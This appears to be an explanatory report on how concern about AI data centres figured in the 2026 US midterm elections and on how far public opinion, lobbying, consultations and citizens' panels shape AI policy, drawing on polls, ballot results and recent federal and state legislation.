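Some of these pollsters have clients with a stake in the results. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, and Cygnal is a Republican firm. On the other side, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point lead over Republicans on AI data centres among battleground voters. But the October NBC poll had no such sponsor, and its 3% figure matches TrueDot's.

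TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps to explain the gap. It randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced them at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in the second half, 33% said "a lot" or "some".

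Many people will apparently say an issue mattered at least somewhat if the question assumes it did. If NBC's question inflated the answers to the same degree, correcting for that would lower its 56% to about a third of voters. That is still far more than the 6% who ranked AI among their top two issues in The Argument's poll that spring.

The 56% is low compared with the figures for other issues in NBC's poll, where 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% said so of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement.

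### Electricity bills and fear of AI

Voters were much more decisive when data centres were on the ballot. Lundry tracked 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, with about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 41 measures, of which that side won 40. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule on reviewing large developments, though the rule did not mention data centres by name.

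These votes are the best evidence that concern about something connected with AI can change how people vote. Voters could decide on the data centre without weighing it against abortion or the price of food, and without abandoning their party. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told a Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way. However, most places had no such measure, and where there was one, residents were often already angry enough to collect signatures.

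Opposition to data centres was much stronger when the project was close to home. Measures that rejected a specific project won 79% of the vote on average, while procedural rules that did not mention data centres won 51%. Lundry found the same pattern in a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, who split evenly at 40% each on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town.

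This looks more like opposition to a neighbouring factory than fear of losing control of AI. In TrueDot's poll, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). "Harms from AI" could mean lost jobs or surveillance as easily as loss of control, so the share who meant loss of control must be smaller than 15%, perhaps much smaller.

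The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 1,000 adults answered in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI and its industry in 13% and utility costs in 10%. The order differs from that in TrueDot's poll, but the balance is similar. Electricity bills may have ranked lower because the researchers didn't offer them as an option.

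The two kinds of concern are connected, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a data centre in their community than those who thought it would do harm. In focus groups, the pollster Brent Buchanan heard people call the buildings "soulless" and worry about surveillance. A data centre may be the only part of the AI industry that voters can do anything about, so some probably voted against one because of worries that a lower electricity bill would not remove.

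Some voters were also angry that politicians weren't listening to them, a complaint that had little to do with technology or bills. In TrueDot's poll, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who named the data centres themselves. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn their council's decision to rezone land for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

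### Did the national swing decide it?

The rival explanation is that Democrats would have won these races regardless of what anyone thought about AI. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that economic issues hurt Trump's party after helping him win in 2024. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a coalition united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, told The Hill that attempts to call the midterms an AI election were "just wish-casting".

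The size of the swing supports this. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups* (2026), based on a survey of more than 100,000 voters, reports Democratic Senate gains in Texas, Kansas, Iowa, Ohio and North Carolina. About seven in ten voters under 30 backed a Democrat for the House, after splitting roughly evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024. Most voters said inflation had caused their families at least moderate hardship.

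AI most plausibly affected the results in Ohio and Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after his advertisements called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Husted's party had reportedly warned in August that the issue was an "anchor" around his neck. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to stop new data centres and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had switched from welcoming the industry to pausing permits. But given the size of Abbott's defeat, even Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who campaigns for AI safety, found it hard to say that Abbott would have won if he had changed his mind earlier.

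The August survey offers some evidence that opposition to data centres influenced how people planned to vote. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% planned to vote Democratic for the House and 25% Republican, and a link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first. Trump praised data centres loudly, so voters who had turned against him may have turned against data centres too.

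Other evidence points the other way. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, yet Republicans overwhelmingly voted for their party's candidates. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had by then also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message, which would make it look less effective than it was.

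If data centres moved votes, the swing to the Democrats should have been larger in precincts near a proposed site than in similar precincts farther away. Researchers could check this, but no such analysis seems to have appeared by early December. For now, the most reasonable estimate is that data centres added something to Democratic margins in a few states and decided few races, if any. Fear of losing control of AI probably had too small an effect for any of these polls to detect.

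Politicians have already drawn conclusions without such an analysis. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear industry money. If they do, the election could change AI policy even though AI probably decided very few races.

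## Whose interests count when AI rules are made

Ordinary people can try to influence AI rules through their legislators, public consultations and, occasionally, citizens' panels. Companies use some of the same channels with more staff and expertise, and also make agreements with governments without anyone else taking part. The public has usually been able to advise on AI but not refuse it, except in local votes on data centres.

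### Does American policy follow the public?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of this question. They checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes covered in national surveys between 1981 and 2002 within four years of the survey. They estimated how much adoption depended on support among middle-income people, support among people richer than 90% of Americans, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

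According to a passage reproduced by Econlib (2014), the average American's preferences had only a "near-zero" impact on policy after accounting for affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the proposed policy changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

Critics mostly object that affluent and middle-income people want the same things. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten, according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked at the 185 proposals on which the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way on 53% of them and the middle group on 47%. If each side had an even chance of winning, a split at least this uneven would happen about two times in five.

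When two groups have such similar preferences, a statistical model can easily attribute influence that both had to only one of them. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argues that Gilens and Page's method can greatly underestimate the influence of the middle group for this reason. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, adds that the middle class and the affluent usually like the same policies most. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent.

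Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replies that getting what you want is different from having influence. Ordinary citizens may get the policies they want just because the affluent want the same ones, and they would find this out only when the two groups disagreed.

In their exchange *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), Enns and the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that neither side has good data on the very rich. This gap matters for AI because the founders and investors with the most at stake are far richer than the people these surveys can measure. Enns also argued that the evidence shows policy responding to the general public, so more political engagement could increase the public's influence.

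### What would count as evidence on AI

Elite respondents and others were on the same side in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, so comparing rich and middle-income people would reveal little about AI policy. Comparing the public with the companies that the rules would bind is more useful.

To show that the public influenced a decision, a researcher would need a case in which most people and the best-organised companies wanted different things. The decision would also have to change after people made their views known, without another powerful group pushing the same way. Otherwise, the companies or that other group may have caused the outcome.

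Lundgren and Tallberg judge that American AI policy, with its emphasis on innovation and the market, fits public preferences worse than European or Chinese policy does, even when they consider only American respondents. This mismatch doesn't prove that officials ignored the public, since laws take years to pass.

### The fight over state laws

The dispute over preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws on the same subject, comes closest to such a test. The House of Representatives passed the ten-year ban on state AI rules in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Prominent technology investors and companies wanted a single national rule, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

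The result suited the many Americans who think the government has done too little to regulate AI. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also written to Congress to oppose the ban, and they had their own powers to protect. So the AI industry can lose badly, but the vote doesn't show that public opinion was the reason.

Supporters tried again in December with the annual defence bill, but Congressman Ted Lieu said the provision "was not going to get in" (Broadband Breakfast, *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*, 2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, from a fund of about $21 billion (Mondaq,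 *March 2026*, 2026). State laws remain in force unless a court blocks them (Farmer, *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI Laws*, 2026).

The companies' complaint has some substance. Jacobs (2025), in *Trump's executive order seeks to centralize AI regulation at the federal level*, reports that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. A small firm that sells software nationally may need legal advice on many of them, which is why Marc Andreessen called the patchwork of state laws "a startup killer". But many of these laws cover matters such as fake election videos, which have little to do with how a company trains a model.

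The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's. Passed in 2024, it required reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's governor had wanted to soften the law since he signed it.

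New York's RAISE Act shows how companies can influence a law without defeating it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Legislators wrote the changes into the law in 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. After Hochul signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law and asked for a federal one.

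A New Yorker who told a pollster that she wanted more regulation would have got it with either the higher or the lower fine. Pollsters rarely ask about the details that determine how strict a law is, such as penalties, deadlines and who must file a report. Legislators therefore get little guidance from public opinion on those details, which are the ones lobbyists concentrate on.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise that combined federal AI rules with a temporary block on state ones (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The block covered state laws on the development of AI models, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on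 developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits or incident reporting.

On 19 November, two weeks after the Democratic victory, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep AI laws that protect people better than the federal one. The federal minimum wage works the same way, since states may require employers to pay more but not less. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

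This looks like responsiveness to voters, because the terms became stricter soon after an election. But Trahan may have preferred a floor all along and accepted less in June because she needed Republican votes. In that case, the election would have changed her bargaining position rather than her view of what voters wanted.

Polls don't clearly favour either side of the dispute. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% of Americans want the federal government, not the states, to take the lead on AI. Those people could still object to losing their state's laws before Congress has replaced them.

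### What became of 10,068 comments

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. According to NITRD (2025), the government office that published the responses, the plan would set out how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and avoid unnecessary burdens on companies. Because this aim was already fixed, people could suggest ways to win the AI race but had little chance of persuading officials not to compete.

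The Institute for Progress, a think tank, analysed 10,068 submissions in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) and found that individuals sent 93% of them. More than 90% of the individuals' comments were very short and negative, with no detailed proposals, and about 95% concerned copyright. Many came from people worried about artists. The 721 submissions from organisations contained 4,784 recommendations. Frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad, and avoided topics such as civil rights and evidence of risks.

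The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the plan the White House published in July. Organisations had asked for AI education, more electricity and data centres, and cooperation between government and business, and the plan contained all three. It went further than they had asked on data centres, promising to reduce environmental regulation. It left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

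Nearly all the individuals had raised copyright, but the plan did not mention it. OpenAI didn't get the looser copyright rules it had requested either, although Trump argued in his speech announcing the plan that enforcement should not go too far. The omission meant the courts would continue to decide whether developers could train models on artists' work without permission, while the training went on.

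Officials had good reason not to treat the comments as a vote, because people chose whether to write and artists had an unusually direct reason to do so. But an illustrator who objects to a company copying her work can explain the problem in two sentences, so officials should count a short comment like hers once rather than ignore it.

Officials also had no legal duty to respond, because the Action Plan was only advice to the government. An American agency must consider the comments it receives when it makes a binding rule. Even a legal duty may not achieve much. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies discuss comments partly to protect themselves in court.

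Tran and colleagues studied 40 federal consultations related to AI to find out whether companies gain control of regulation by overwhelming officials with technical information that nobody else can match. They found little sign of this. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

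The researchers measured what people sent, not what officials did with it, so this doesn't show that businesses had less influence. Companies can also make their case in private meetings. The researchers excluded about three-quarters of the 13,698 comments they collected because they were too short, and individuals had written most of the excluded comments. Officials who look for data and technical proposals probably make a similar selection.

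### Consultation in Australia and Colombia

Other governments have also struggled to reach ordinary people. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared an American consultation on freely downloadable AI models with broader ones in Australia and Colombia.

| Country | Submissions | Share from individuals | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 326 | 74% | Individuals |
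| Australia | 510 | 36% of those published | Individuals |
| Colombia | 73 | 1% | Academics, 58% |

None of the three governments advertised widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found no evidence of a real exchange between officials and the people who wrote to them. Australia tried hardest, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and several smaller meetings, but it did not publish who attended.

Australia's 2023 consultation seemed at first to influence policy. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which many submissions had supported. In December 2025 it dropped the proposal and decided to rely mostly on existing laws. The people who had responded to the consultation had no way to make the government keep the proposal.

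### Lobbying and private agreements

Companies can speak to officials long before a law reaches a vote. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI privately argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, *Time* magazine reported in 2023. The final law took that approach, but it still placed duties on the developers of the most capable models. Other companies and some European governments also wanted lighter rules, so it is impossible to say how much OpenAI's lobbying achieved.

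Decisions inside the White House are even harder to trace. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the US government access to some frontier models for up to 90 days before release. The order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the maximum to 30 days, kept the scheme voluntary and ruled out mandatory licences. Mondaq attributes the delay in signing to discussions within the administration. Executive orders don't require a public comment period, so people outside the government had no formal chance to argue for keeping the 90-day limit.

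On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The public, Congress and the companies' own workers had no part in the agreement.

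The accord could still do some good. The six companies could adopt it without waiting for Congress, and an auditor might find a fault that a company had missed. But the accord's value depends on what happens when a company violates it.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including every signatory of the 2026 accord except xAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on the promise to protect their models from theft. A company may protect its models well and keep the details secret, so a zero isn't proof of a broken promise. But the White House had created no way to monitor the companies, and outsiders could not tell which had kept their promises.

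### Citizens' panels and the companies' own experiments

A citizens' assembly is designed to avoid hearing only from people who choose to turn up. Organisers select members by lottery, adjust the group to resemble the population, and give members time to question experts before making recommendations. This shows what people think after they have studied a subject, which an ordinary poll cannot show.

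Belgium held such a panel on AI in early 2024, and 60 randomly chosen residents met over three weekends. The European Parliament approved the AI Act before they had finished, so they could hardly have influenced its main terms. In the UK, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 people for a People's Panel on AI during the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They attended public events alongside the summit and wrote recommendations, but had no formal role in the summit itself.

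AI companies have run their own experiments. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults for rules that a chatbot should follow. The group roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

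About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic already used. A small model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on other tasks. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This changed a widely used product, but the change was small, and Anthropic decided which principle to adopt.

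OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. It said from the start that the results would not be binding. In 2025 it compared its rules for its models with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and adopted some of the changes they favoured.

| Project | How participants were chosen | What they could decide | Could they ask that a system not be built? |
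|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Lottery, 60 people | Recommendations to the government | Yes, as advice |
| UK People's Panel, 2023 | Lottery, 11 people | Recommendations to anyone who would listen | Yes, as advice |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 people, matched to the US population | Principles for an experimental model | No |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI chose the teams, which found their own participants | Methods of consultation | No |

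In both projects, the company assumed it would build a chatbot and asked only how the chatbot should behave. Someone who thought a more powerful model was too dangerous to train had no useful way to say so. The projects are therefore a poor answer to the objection that developers risk people's lives without their consent. In the data-centre votes of November 2026, residents of some towns could reject a specific proposal and the result had legal force, but nobody has held a comparable vote on training a model.

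### Should experts decide instead?

There is a reasonable case for giving the public less say. Most people can't judge whether a safety test would reveal a dangerous ability, or how much computing power should make a model subject to a law. A poll majority for "more regulation" doesn't specify what to regulate or what people would give up for it. Majorities can also want things that are hard to combine, such as faster progress than China and slower progress overall, and can neglect minorities' interests.

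California gave experts a leading role after its governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on testing powerful models. He asked a group of researchers for advice, and they invited comments on a draft. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records more than 60 responses, mostly from universities, companies and civil society groups. A law that followed, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The process was quick and well informed, and it produced a law after the previous attempt had failed.

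Many AI policy questions are only partly technical. Engineers may be able to estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a virus, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how much of that risk other people should accept in return for earlier medical treatments. Drug regulation divides these tasks fairly well. Legislators decide that drugs must be safe and effective before a company can sell them, and specialists decide whether a particular drug meets the standard.

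Experts also have interests of their own. Aaronson and Moreno note that the specialists who advise governments on AI often work for major AI suppliers or have ties to them. Experts disagree about the size of the danger and the right pace of development, so a government that defers to them still has to choose which ones to follow. Public panels could show which risks informed people are willing to accept, though they can't settle the technical disputes.

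### What the incoming Congress has announced

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

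Several members of Congress want new AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

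Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four from Republicans. Trump can veto what passes, and Democrats are 31 House seats and 11 Senate seats short of the two-thirds needed to override him. He recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". National Law Review therefore expects preemption to stall and state laws to keep setting the standard companies must meet.

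Some of the obstacles are inside the Democratic Party, whose members disagree about licences, liability and taxes. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can draft bills and respond to incidents but cannot pass laws by itself.

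Congress has moved faster on data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct regulators to protect households from the costs that data centres add to electricity bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election, so the result didn't prompt it, though it may have helped win votes. Voters have made their wishes clearer on electricity costs than on any other part of AI policy, and senators can act on those costs without taking a position on superintelligence.
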